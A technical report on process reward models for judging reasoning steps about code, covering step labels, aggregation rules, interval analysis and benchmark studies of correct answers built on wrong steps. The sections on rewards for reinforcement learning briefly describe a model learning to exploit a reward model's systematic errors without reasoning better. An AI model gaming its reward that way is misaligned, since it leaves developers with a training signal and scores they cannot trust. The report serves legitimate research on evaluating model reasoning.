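# Supervising reasoning steps about code when no executable check exists: process reward models and their limits

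## What is step-level supervision, and which claims about code cannot be run?

Step-level supervision is a way of training and testing language models that attaches a judgement to every step of a chain of reasoning, and not only to the answer at the end. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, usually works through a hard question in writing before it commits to an answer. Developers want a measure of how good that work is, so that they can pick the best of several attempts or train the model further. If they score only the final answer or the finished program, the score is an outcome reward. If they score each step, the scores are process rewards. (Papers also speak of outcome supervision and process supervision, and mean the same split.)

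A few lines of C show the difference. This function copies up to `n` characters into the 16-slot array `buf`, then writes a zero to mark the end of the text. `n` is unsigned, so it cannot be negative.

```c
void store(const char *src, unsigned n) {
    char buf[16];
    if (n > 16) n = 16;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++) buf[i] = src[i];
    buf[n] = 0;
}
```

Suppose someone asks a model whether the function can ever write outside `buf`, and the model answers in four steps:

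1. `buf` has 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15.
2. After the `if`, `n` is at most 16.
3. The loop's last pass writes `buf[n]`, so when `n` is 16 the loop writes past the end.
4. Yes, the function can write outside `buf`.

The answer is correct, but step 3 is wrong. The loop stops at `n − 1` and stays inside the array; the out-of-bounds write is on the line after the loop. The outcome reward is 1, full marks, because the "yes" matches the known answer. A step label rates a single step, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the first three labels here are 1, 1, 0. The error in step 3 matters because a programmer who relied on that step would shorten the loop and leave the bug in place.

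Research comparing step-level supervision with outcome supervision began with school arithmetic. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) found that both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but that a low rate of errors in the steps required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder maths problems and about 800,000 human step labels. It found that a model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often than one trained on outcomes, regardless of the number of candidates. Neither paper tested reasoning about code.

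Step labels can help even when the only aim is to get more right answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a failed attempt caused the failure. On hard problems most attempts contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" at the end teaches a model very little. If the chain about `store` had ended in "no", its outcome reward would have been 0, which would not have singled out step 3.

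### How a process reward model scores a chain

People cannot label steps as fast as models write them. Developers therefore train a second model on a stock of labelled steps and let it score the rest. This is a process reward model, or PRM. It takes the task x and the steps up to and including step i, and returns a score between 0 and 1:

rᵢ = PRM(x, s₁, …, sᵢ)

An outcome reward model, by contrast, takes the task and the whole response and returns one probability that the final answer is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes both types of model. The process reward model's score for step 2 cannot depend on steps 3 and 4, because they are not among its inputs.

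Most PRMs are language models with a changed output. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that produces a single number at the end of each step. Lightman's team kept the ordinary output and trained the model to produce the label as a single token at the end of each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes generative PRMs, which write a critique of the step and then derive a score from it.

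For a PRM that returns a bare score, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy between scores and labels. With yᵢ as the label of step i, the loss on one chain is

loss = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Take the labels 1, 1, 0 from above and suppose the PRM scores those steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. With natural logarithms the three terms are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.22, a loss of 0.43. If the PRM had scored the wrong step 0.8, that one term would be 1.61 and the loss 1.82. Training adjusts the model to bring the sum down over many chains, so confident mistakes cost the most. (Where labels are fractions and not plain 0 or 1, some teams use squared error.)

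This formula depends on the label, not on whether the step is true, so a PRM trained on bad labels will reproduce them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise distinguishes a PRM, which predicts whether a step is right, from a programmatic check, which establishes it.

Step 4 of the example is a true statement that rests on a false one. Uesato and colleagues defined the label as whether the steps *so far* are correct, so step 4 gets a 0, as does everything else after the first mistake. In most of Lightman's data, the human labellers stopped at the first bad step, so step 4 would have no label, and a PRM trained that way has little training in scoring what comes after an error.

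### From step scores to one number

To compare two chains, we have to reduce each list of step scores to a single number. The common rules are to take the last score, the minimum, or the product. Suppose the PRM gives the flawed chain 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and gives a second chain, which is correct throughout but clumsily worded, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 (the figures are invented).

| Rule | Flawed chain (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8) | Correct chain (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7) |
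|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Choosing by the last score selects the flawed chain, while the other two rules select the correct one. Lightman and colleagues adopted the product because, if each score is the probability that its step is correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The product also penalises length. A chain of ten sound steps at 0.8 each comes to 0.11, less than the flawed chain's 0.13. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists the average as another option, but the average can hide a bad step in a long chain. One step at 0.2 among nineteen at 0.9 still leaves an average of 0.87.

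Choosing between the product and the minimum of the step scores made little difference in Lightman's experiment. With 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, the product led to a correct pick on 78.2% of test problems and the minimum on 77.6%. How well the last score works depends on how the PRM got its labels. Zhang and colleagues found it clearly the best rule for PRMs trained on rollout labels, which estimate a step's worth by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the known answer. The product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a judging model. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rollout-trained score already forecasts how the whole chain will end, so multiplying several of these overlapping forecasts doesn't give a meaningful probability. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the same split for the last score. That rule may do badly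 for human-labelled PRMs partly because labels are missing after the first error, though neither paper tests that.

Taking the minimum step score has a drawback too, because it can make a PRM work much like an outcome model. In four publicly released PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. The final step usually contains the answer, so taking the minimum for those responses amounts to judging the answer. All of these measurements come from mathematics. They are a reason to check the aggregation rule when applying a PRM to code, but not a strong reason to expect a particular rule to work best.

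### Choosing answers and supplying rewards

A PRM has two main uses. The simpler is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to the same question, the PRM scores each reasoning chain, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. A variant of this method scores partial chains as the model writes them and drops the weak ones before they are finished.

The other use is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, receives a reward for each, and learns to produce more of the kind that scored well. In the DeepMind study, the model sampled 96 candidates for the next step, the procedure kept the one with the highest PRM score and continued from there, and the team then trained the model on the resulting chains. This left 12.9% of final answers wrong, and 3.8% of the solutions with right answers contained a faulty step. Using an outcome-trained reward model to choose among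 whole solutions gave 12.7% and 3.4%. Step-level rewards therefore gave no additional benefit in reinforcement learning on easy arithmetic, and the step error counts are noisy enough that the small difference between 3.8% and 3.4% means little.

Later work has not made the case much stronger. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a wide survey that PRMs often beat outcome models at selection when reliable step scores are available. It finds their advantage in reinforcement learning less clear, with outcome rewards sometimes doing better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on PRM scores as the primary reward, because a model can learn to exploit the PRM's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

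Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to a PRM's errors than best-of-N selection is. Best-of-N selection ranks a small, fixed set of answers that the model would have written anyway, so the PRM's errors matter only when one of those answers contains a step it misjudges. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so if the PRM overrates some style of wrong step, training makes that style more common for as long as the score keeps rising.

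### Four kinds of claim about code

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) names code alongside mathematics as a field where automatic checks supply reliable rewards, in contrast to fields like creative writing. That is fair for finished programs with good tests, but a chain of reasoning about a program consists of claims, which cannot be compiled. Claims about code fall into four kinds, depending on whether some run of the program would settle them.

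Some claims concern the program's state on one given input, such as "if the caller passes 20, `n` holds 16 when the loop starts." Anyone with a debugger can settle such a claim in a minute, and a script can settle a million of them, so labels for these steps are about as easy to produce and as certain as labels can be.

Other claims concern all inputs. "The last line always writes inside `buf`" is one, and it is false, which a single run with `n` equal to 16 is enough to show. Any number of runs with `n` between 0 and 15 would have gone well, and would have proved nothing. Nor is trying everything a way out: a 64-bit `n` has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and at a billion runs per second it would take some 585 years to get through them, before anyone had varied the text in `src`. Even the run that refutes the claim needs a tool that watches for the right thing, because C does not check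 array bounds and the stray write may cause no visible error. (Claims that a loop always ends are worse still. A run that has not stopped yet refutes nothing by itself.)

The asymmetry is reversed for claims that a bad input exists. One run can confirm that "some input makes this function write outside `buf`", but no number of failed attempts can refute it. This is why it is much easier to confirm that code is vulnerable than that it is safe.

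Some claims are about code or an environment that the reviewer doesn't have. For example, an engineer at a payment company could quickly test the claim "the payment server returns an error for a duplicate request", but a reviewer with only the client's source code has nothing to run. Reviewers have the same problem when a claim depends on a closed library, missing hardware or the real contents of a production database.

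The last kind of claim is about intent or relevance, such as "whoever wrote the cap at 16 meant to leave room for the closing zero" or "the cap is the line to look at first". Running the code can't directly test either one. Labelling steps in mathematics can also require judgements of relevance. Under Lightman and colleagues' instructions, a step was labelled positive only if it was correct and made progress towards the solution, while a correct step that made no progress was labelled neutral.

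Three of the four steps about `store` can be checked against the declaration or with a single run. Step 1 follows from the declaration. A run with `n` set to 16 and a log of the slots that the loop writes shows that step 3 is wrong, and a run with the same input confirms the "yes" in step 4. Step 2, "`n` is at most 16", is true and looks trivial, but no single run can confirm it because it covers every value `n` can take at that point.

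If a team labelled all-inputs claims for PRM training by running programs, it could trust only the "wrong" labels, because "right" would mean only that no run so far had used an input that makes the claim false. The rest of this report deals mainly with claims about all inputs and claims about existing code that nobody can run on the spot. Single-input claims are mostly useful for measuring a model's errors, since running the code gives the true answer. Intent and relevance come up only where a human or model judge has to weigh them along with correctness.

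## Why is a value-range or state-tracking step hard to check?

The step "`n` is at most 16" in the `store` example is a claim about a value range, an interval said to contain every value a variable can take at one point in the program. Arguments about memory safety consist largely of such claims, because the usual question is whether an index can fall outside its array. A reader works out a value range by state tracking, which means following the variables' values from line to line. This is routine for a single input, but to cover all inputs the reader has to follow sets of values, and a loop can change these sets on every pass.

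Static analysers, which derive properties of a program from its text, find the values a variable can take with a standard method called abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser goes through the program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. The simplest description is an interval, such as [1, 2] for "1 or 2" or [−∞, ∞] for "any integer". Few people write arguments about code this way, but the method defines exactly when a range claim is right, and most sentences about ranges correspond to one of its operations.

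### Interval analysis on a small loop

*Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis* (Mitchell, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a program much like this one as its running example, where the aim is to prove that `a` always equals 6 at the end.

```c
int a = input();
if (a > 6) a = 0;
while (a < 6) a = a + 1;
```

A transfer operation gives the effect of one statement on an interval. For example, `a = a + 1` turns [0, 5] into [1, 6]. Subtraction takes a little more care. The interval for [a, b] − [c, d] is [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference comes from subtracting the largest number in the second interval from the smallest number in the first.

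A filter operation applies a branch's condition to a variable's interval. After the input, `a` could be anything, but its interval shrinks to [7, ∞] on the path where `a > 6` holds and to [−∞, 6] on the other path.

When two paths meet, a join takes the smallest interval that covers the intervals from both. Joining [−1, 2] with [4, 7] gives [−1, 7]. That interval contains 3, which neither path can produce, so even a correct join can lose information.

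Suppose `a` is 0 when the loop starts, so its interval at the top of the loop is [0, 0]. The filter `a < 6` leaves that unchanged, the addition gives [1, 1], and the join with the starting interval gives [0, 1]. The second round gives [0, 2], and the sixth gives [0, 6]. In the seventh round, the filter cuts [0, 6] to [0, 5], the addition gives [1, 6], and the join gives [0, 6] again. The interval hasn't changed, so the analysis has reached a fixed point and can stop. The loop exits when `a < 6` is false, and filtering [0, 6] by `a >= 6` leaves [6, 6].

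(That was for a start at 0. With arbitrary input, `a` is in [−∞, 6] after the `if`, one round shows that the interval is already stable, and the exit is again [6, 6].)

With a million in place of the 6, the same procedure would need a million rounds, and on some loops it would never finish. Widening, the remaining operation, avoids this by moving any interval bound that has changed out to infinity. The first round takes [0, 0] to [0, ∞], the second adds nothing new, and the analysis stops. The filter at the exit now leaves [6, ∞], which is true but doesn't prove that `a` equals 6. Tools often recover the lost information by narrowing, for instance by applying the loop's exit condition after the widened result has settled, as course slides from the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2026) describe. Here one more pass without widening brings [0, ∞] back to [0, 6], and the exit interval back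 to [6, 6].

### A range can be correct and useless

Suppose three models each end their argument with a different range for `a` after the loop.

| Claimed range | Sound (leaves out no possible value) | Precise enough to prove `a` equals 6 |
|---|---|---|
| [6, 6] | yes | yes |
| [4, 10] | yes | no |
| [8, 10] | no | no |

When started at 0, the loop ends with `a` at 6, so one test run refutes [8, 10]. Runs can't confirm [6, 6] or [4, 10], since both are claims about all inputs. They also can't show that [4, 10] is loose, because an untested input might still produce a 4. Runs bound the range from the inside by showing which values occur, and a sound analysis bounds it from the outside by ruling out other values. Here a run shows that 6 occurs and the analysis shows that nothing else can, so [6, 6] is exact.

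The soundness of a range depends only on the program, but how precise it needs to be also depends on the question. If the next line were `buf[a] = 0` and `buf` had 16 slots, [4, 10] would be enough to show that the write is in bounds. A labeller who saw the code and the step but not the question couldn't tell whether the step was useful.

A single right-or-wrong label therefore has to record either soundness or whether the step proves the goal, and both choices cause problems. If the label records only soundness, [−∞, ∞] gets full marks at every point of every program, and a model trained on those rewards could learn to write "`a` can be any integer" and stop there. If the label records only whether the step proves the goal, [4, 10] gets the same 0 as [8, 10], even though [4, 10] is sound and [8, 10] is not. Lightman's team met a milder form of this problem in mathematics, which is why they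 used a neutral label for correct steps that make no progress, but with ranges a model can produce an unlimited number of sound, useless steps.

Some analysis tools let a language model make choices that affect only precision, so the result stays sound whatever the model does. Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025) take this approach in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*. *ABSINT-AI* applies it to objects in memory and reports up to 34% fewer false positives than analyses with fixed settings.

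A mechanical labeller also needs a "don't know" label. No algorithm can decide every question about what programs do, so checkers work on approximations. For a checker to be sound, any property it proves of the approximation must also hold for the program (Cousot, 2000), but it may be unable to prove some properties that do hold. When an analyser fails to prove a range, the range may be wrong, or the analyser may have been too coarse, so a team that labels every such failure 0 will mislabel some true steps.

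### A safety argument that reads well and fails

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, give a good example of a range error in prose. Their function searches a string for a character, beginning at position `start`. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

```c
unsigned len = strlen(str);
for (unsigned i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++) {
    if (str[i] == goal) return i;
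}
```

When asked whether the access `str[i]` is safe, given that `str` is not null and ends in a zero as C strings should, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 2.0 Flash answered in several runs that it is. It argued roughly that the loop stops at the closing zero and that the condition `i < len` keeps `i` from running past the end, so that every access lands inside the string or on its closing zero.

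The string "abc" occupies four slots, numbered 0 to 3, and its `len` is 3. If `start` is 5, the program reads `str[5]` before it compares 5 with 3, because C evaluates `&&` from left to right. If the array holds only those four characters, the read is out of bounds. The comparison would have prevented this read if it had come first.

The argument is persuasive because `i < len` really does hold in the loop's body, where `i` lies in [0, 2] for this string. It doesn't hold at the read inside the loop condition, where `i` can still be whatever the caller passed. In the terms of interval analysis, the agent applied a filter one operation early. Its sentence about `i < len` names no point in the program, so a labeller has to supply one, and it is easy to supply the body. (Swapping the two halves of the condition fixes the code.)

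The published ground truth also needs correcting. Sistla and colleagues write that the access goes out of bounds if `start >= len`. But with "abc" and `start` equal to 3, the program reads the terminating zero, which is a legal access, and stops. Later passes are safe too, because `i` only grows from a value below `len` and so reaches at most `len`. The access can go out of bounds only if `start > len` and the array has no spare room after the string. One of the agent's answers, which the paper prints as correct, includes the step that `str[len]` is readable. A labeller who used the paper's condition would mark that true step wrong.

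Something similar happens in the paper's next example, where a function returns `x[index]` whenever `index < len`. The agent called this safe, which overlooks a negative `index`: the check gives the range an upper end and no lower one. The paper contrasts this with an answer that it marks as correct. But that answer includes the claim that `index < len` is true when `index` is non-negative and `len` is negative, which is impossible. Its overall verdict, that the access may be unsafe, is still right. These are small slips by people who study faulty reasoning about code, and they are the size of thing that a step label has to catch. (Sistla and colleagues go on to translate such arguments into logic for a tool to check.)

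### Models as interval analysers

Mitchell and colleagues tested whether models can do interval analysis. They took 22 C programs from SV-COMP 2019, a competition for software verification tools, translated them into a small teaching language and marked each program location. The models had to give an interval for every variable at every location. Ultimate Automizer, an established verification tool, then checked whether each location's intervals were sound, so the grading didn't depend on test runs.

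The team tried two prompting strategies. In the compositional strategy, the model works through the program statement by statement. In the equation strategy, it first writes an equation for each location, such as "the range at the top of the loop is the join of the range before the loop and the range after the body, filtered by the loop condition". It then re-evaluates the equations until the ranges stop changing. The table gives combined results for all 22 programs, which have 279 locations in total. Locations for which a model gave no final answer count as failures.

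| Model | Equations correct | Sound locations, equation strategy | Sound locations, compositional strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 97% | 65% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 49% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | about 80% | 31% | 69% |

The models were mostly right about how ranges flow through a program, but went wrong in calculating them. On `deep-nested.c`, which has six nested loops, Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o each wrote all 33 equations correctly. Gemini then reached sound ranges at 21 of the 33 locations, Llama at 4, and GPT-4o never produced a final answer. Many answers in the equation strategy were missing because models kept returning to locations whose ranges had already stopped changing.

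Mitchell and colleagues also ran two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on four of the harder programs. Both models got every location right on three of them. On the fourth, `deep-nested.c`, R1 got 31 of 33 locations right with the equation strategy but only 8 with the compositional one, while o1 got at most 10 with either.

The tool checked only whether the range at each location was sound, so a model that wrote [−∞, ∞] everywhere would have scored 100%. A sound range can also come from an incorrect step. Gemini once filtered [0, 0] by `i <= 9` and got [0, 9]. This is an error because a filter can never enlarge an interval, but [0, 9] passes as sound because it contains 0. On `mono-crafted_7.c`, R1 got 3 of its 17 equations wrong, yet all 17 of its final ranges were sound. It must therefore be clear whether a label for a range step applies to the range or to its derivation.

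These figures come from the March 2025 version of the study, which tested models that were already ageing. The study appeared that October as *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters*. Newer models do much better on at least one kind of claim about all inputs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested models on whether C programs from SV-COMP 2025 always finish. Given extra computation when answering, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have ranked just behind the best verification tool. But the models often failed to supply a valid witness, the evidence that would support the prediction. This is a problem for step-level supervision, because a checker could have used the witness.

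*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics* (2025) asked models to write formal specifications that hold for every execution. Here too, the models struggled with loops, though they coped with simple control flow. Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour disrupted some of their answers.

### Approximate values

Perhaps models would do better if they only had to say roughly what a variable holds. Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSense*, tested this on real software. They collected 744 Python, C and Java projects, ran them and recorded the values at each statement, which gave them certain answers to compare with. Exact values turned out to be hard for the models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of 14, predicted the output of three-statement blocks about 20% of the time in Python and under 10% in C. Given a loop and the function's input, models found it easier to say how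 many times the loop would run than what a variable would hold afterwards. (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, study the mistakes models make when they simulate execution in this way.)

To test the approximate version, Roy and colleagues sorted concrete values into broad categories and asked models for the category. With only the definitions in the prompt, models did no better than on exact values. With three worked examples, every model did better on categories, partly because a guess is more likely to hit a broad category than an exact number. The lack of improvement with definitions alone matters more, because a team would naturally give a model the rule and ask it to apply that rule when judging range steps. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* tests a related ability, whether models follow explicit rules for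 executing small C programs, and finds that they lean on priors instead.

A category in *CodeSense* describes one value in one run, so a correct answer there is not a sound range, which must include every value that can occur but may include others. Prose blurs this distinction. It also blurs the difference between a sound range and a range of inputs that all produce some result. Roy and colleagues give the example of a function whose dangerous line a tester can reach with any input between 100 and 150. That interval may leave out other inputs that reach the line, but it mustn't include any that don't. The phrase "between 100 and 150" could describe either kind of range. Narrowing the tester's interval is harmless, but narrowing a sound range may make it unsound by leaving out a value that occurs.

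### Where a step ends, and what it depends on

All of this assumes that the argument is already split into steps. Developers often split at line breaks or sentences, which works fairly well for school arithmetic, but a sentence about code can make several claims at once. "Since the string ends in a zero and `i < len`, the access is safe" contains a fact about the string, a fact about `i` that is true only at some points in the code, and a conclusion. If the whole sentence gets one label, a reader can't tell from it which part failed.

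Loops make it even harder to divide the reasoning into steps. In the worked example, the third round gave the interval [0, 3] for `a` at the top of the loop. This is a correct intermediate result, but it is unsound as a claim about the program because `a` later reaches 6. A labeller who sees the line on its own could justify marking it correct or incorrect.

Proofs by induction are also hard to check one step at a time. To prove that `a` never exceeds 6 at the top of the loop, you show that this holds at the start and that if it holds before a pass, it holds after the pass. Neither half proves the claim alone, and the model writing the proof may well state the claim first and justify it two steps later. A process reward model that scores the opening claim has to predict whether the justification will follow.

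A step can also be hard to check because it depends on code that isn't shown. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct*, observe that models usually reason about fragments of a program, so their conclusions rest on assumptions about the rest. Sistla and colleagues saw this when they asked the agent whether two snippets were equivalent. One called `has_value()` and the other `IsEmpty()`, and the agent concluded from common C++ naming habits that they were logical opposites, without having seen either function. Supplying the definitions didn't fix the problem, so missing context was only part of the cause.

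Even when the other functions are available, fitting them together is a separate task. *Local Success Does Not Compose* tests this with 400 new programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Models must write specifications that hold across two to five interacting functions. Leading models had gotten over 58% of programs through the verifier on earlier single-function tests, but that skill did not carry over to the new programs.

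In the string search, the statement "the access is safe" is true of a project if every caller in it passes a `start` no greater than the string's length. To label the statement, someone has to find every call and work out a value range for `start` at each one, which may depend on further calls in other files. The correct label can also change from 1 to 0 later, without any change to the function, if someone adds a call that passes a larger `start`.

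## How often does a right answer about code rest on wrong steps?

For claims about a single input, researchers can count how often a right answer comes with wrong steps. They can have a model predict a program's output and some of its intermediate variable values, then run the program and compare. Several benchmarks, including *CoRE* (2026), test both kinds of prediction. The cases where the model gets the output right but an intermediate value wrong give some idea of what an outcome reward misses on claims that can't be checked by running code.

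### Print statements as checkpoints

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, used the same idea to train a model as well as to test it. They had GPT-4o add print statements to short Python programs: after important assignments, after each loop (never inside one, because the output would get too long) and just before the function returns. An invented example:

```python
def is_long(s):
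    t = s.strip()
    print(f't: {t}')
    n = len(t)
    print(f'n: {n}')
    res = n > 3
    print(f'res: {res}')
    return res
```

The Python interpreter runs the program, and each printed line becomes a checkpoint with a known value. The model gets the program and its input but not the output. At each checkpoint it writes its reasoning and then predicts the value, and at the end it predicts the return value. (In a second version of the task, it gets the return value and has to find an input that produces it.) If the input is `" abcd"`, the true value of `n` is 4, but a model that miscounts and writes `n: 5` still arrives at the correct answer, `True`.

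A checkpoint scores 1 if the prediction matches exactly and 0 if it doesn't. Wang's team gave all the checkpoints in a program a combined weight of 1, the same as the final answer. One of their examples has six checkpoints, three of them wrong, followed by a right answer. It earns 1.48 out of 2, where a final-answer reward would have given it full marks. The last wrong checkpoint is the return value itself, so the right answer contradicts the step just before it. (The closing text mentions the expected answer, which a model predicting an output wouldn't have, so this may be an illustration and not a real transcript.)

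For training, these scores have to become a signal for each step. Wang's team sampled five responses per program. At checkpoint i, response g receives

A(i, g) = (r(i, g) − mᵢ) / (σᵢ + ε) + λ · r(i, g) · (1 + f(i, g))

Here r is the 0-or-1 score, and mᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the five responses' scores at that checkpoint. The variable f is the share of the response's later checkpoints that are right, and it is set to 0 at the last checkpoint. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and the team set λ to 0.3. The first term compares responses with each other, and the second gives a correct step extra credit when correct steps follow it in the same response.

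Suppose three of the five responses get the second of four checkpoints right. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. A response that gets this checkpoint and both later ones right receives 0.82 + 0.60 = 1.42. One that gets this checkpoint right but fails both later ones receives 0.82 + 0.30 = 1.12. The two that get this checkpoint wrong receive −1.22 each. Most of the signal therefore comes from the comparison between responses. The extra credit is fairly crude, since it counts later successes whether or not they depend on the step.

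The team trained another version with a reward for the final answer only, to find out what the checkpoint rewards add. Both versions had 7 billion parameters and had first learned from worked examples that included the checkpoints. CRUXEval consists of short Python functions, LiveCodeBench consists of programs from coding contests, and REval contains questions about points in the middle of a run.

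| Task | Final-answer reward only | Step and final rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, predict the output | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| CRUXEval, find an input | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, predict the output | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, find an input | 81.0% | 84.5% |
| REval, variable values | 69.1% | 82.3% |
| REval, next line to run | 53.2% | 63.1% |

Step rewards raised scores by about 4 points on final answers and by 10 to 13 points on questions about intermediate values and paths. The effect was smaller on writing new programs, where the trained model scored 90.1% on the HumanEval benchmark and the starting model scored 88.4%.

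Much of the benefit seems to depend on having the print statements at test time. Without them, StepCodeReasoner averaged 84.8% on CRUXEval and 77.0% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the 86.0% and 77.7% of a 7-billion-parameter model trained without checkpoint rewards in *CodeReasoner* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that their model has internalised execution, but it is equally consistent with the model having learned to use checkpoints well.

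### A lower bound from two averages

Wang's team also measured how many checkpoints each model got right on CRUXEval's output task. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming every problem has the same number of checkpoints.

| Model | Checkpoints right | Final answers right | Wrong checkpoints within right answers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.2% | 75.2% | 32% |
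| CODEI/O-7B | 56.8% | 62.5% | 9% |
| CodeReasoner-7B | 63.5% | 85.6% | 26% |
| Worked examples, then final-answer reward | 66.3% | 84.5% | 22% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% | 12% |

CodeReasoner got 36.5% of checkpoints and 14.4% of final answers wrong. Even if every checkpoint in the failed problems was wrong, those would account for only 14.4 of the 36.5 points. The other 22.1 must come from the 85.6% of problems it answered correctly, so at least 26% (22.1/85.6) of the checkpoints in those problems were wrong. In general, with step accuracy s and final accuracy f, the lower bound is 1 − s/f. The bound is weak when the two accuracies are close, which is why CODEI/O's is only 9% even though nearly half of its checkpoints were wrong.

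At least 26% of CodeReasoner's right answers must contain a wrong checkpoint, because that share is smallest when the errors are concentrated in as few reasoning chains as possible. If the errors were independent and each problem had three checkpoints, the share would be 59%.

The CodeReasoner figure is especially open to doubt because the model never learned this format and matching is exact, so a stray quotation mark can count as an error. Its responses were also about a third shorter than StepCodeReasoner's, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the predicted checkpoint values. The 85.6% may therefore come from responses without checkpoints, in which case the two averages don't cover the same chains.

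The fourth row is better evidence, because that model did learn the format. Its bound is 22%, or 25% if one uses the 88.0% from the comparison of rewards, which should be the same model on the same task. (The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

The number of checkpoints also varies between problems. CRUXEval functions have between 1 and 7, with an average of 3.2, and the failed ones probably have more than the others. If they had twice as many on average, the bound would fall from 26% to 15% for CodeReasoner and from 22% to 9% for the model in the fourth row. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the effect would be small only if the failed problems had many more checkpoints than the others. Wang and colleagues' own averages suggest that step rewards make right answers reached by flawed reasoning roughly half as common, although they write that the rewards effectively eliminate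 such answers.

### Judging the text between checkpoints

A checkpoint tests a value but not the reasoning that led to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a PRM could check that reasoning, but they doubt that current models are good enough. When they asked models to judge predicted checkpoint values, which an interpreter judges correctly every time by construction, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right 64.8% of the time and GPT-4o 72.6%.

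These two numbers are hard to interpret, because the paper gives neither the number of steps judged nor the share that were wrong. If the steps came from StepCodeReasoner, about 80.7% of them would be right, and a judge that accepted everything would beat GPT-4o. On CodeReasoner's steps the same lazy judge would get 63.5%. Accuracy alone also hides how many of the mistakes were false acceptances. Both models are from 2024, so newer ones may do better. (Why judges accept wrong steps is a question for a later section.)

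In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to predict the outputs of 479 contest programs from LiveCodeBench and explain their reasoning. Most of the models could try again, up to five times, after being told that an answer was wrong. Human experts then read every chain of reasoning that ended in a right answer and labelled it three times, independently and without knowing which model wrote it. To pass, a chain had to describe correctly how the program's control and data flow lead from input to output.

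| Model | Right answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

The 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 is one program each. However, those two models and Qwen3-Coder came out after LiveCodeBench and may have been trained on its programs.

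Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also rewrote the programs without changing what they do. After a rewrite that moved a loop's last passes outside the loop, GPT-5.2 fell to 29.0% and Gemini 3 to 29.6%. They conclude that the models lack a stable grasp of semantics. But all nine models, weak or strong, kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores. The same pattern would appear if only about three programs in ten had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures, so these drops aren't strong evidence against the experts' labels.

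Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's results are harder to explain, at 10% here and 32% or more in the checkpoint test. The programs differ, and the first figure counts chains while the second counts checkpoints, but the chain-level figure should be higher. The checkpoint format may cause extra mistakes, or a model that chooses its own steps may leave out values it is unsure of. Experts may also forgive or miss small errors that an exact match catches. A team that labels free text by hand should expect to find fewer errors than an interpreter would.

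### Right verdicts without a valid proof

Strong models do much worse when they have to supply evidence for a claim that isn't about one given input. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* tested models on 2,328 C programs. GPT-5 was very good at predicting which of them can run forever, scoring 0.97 on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. A model that predicted an endless run also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle that the run can follow forever. Ultimate Automizer checked the witnesses.

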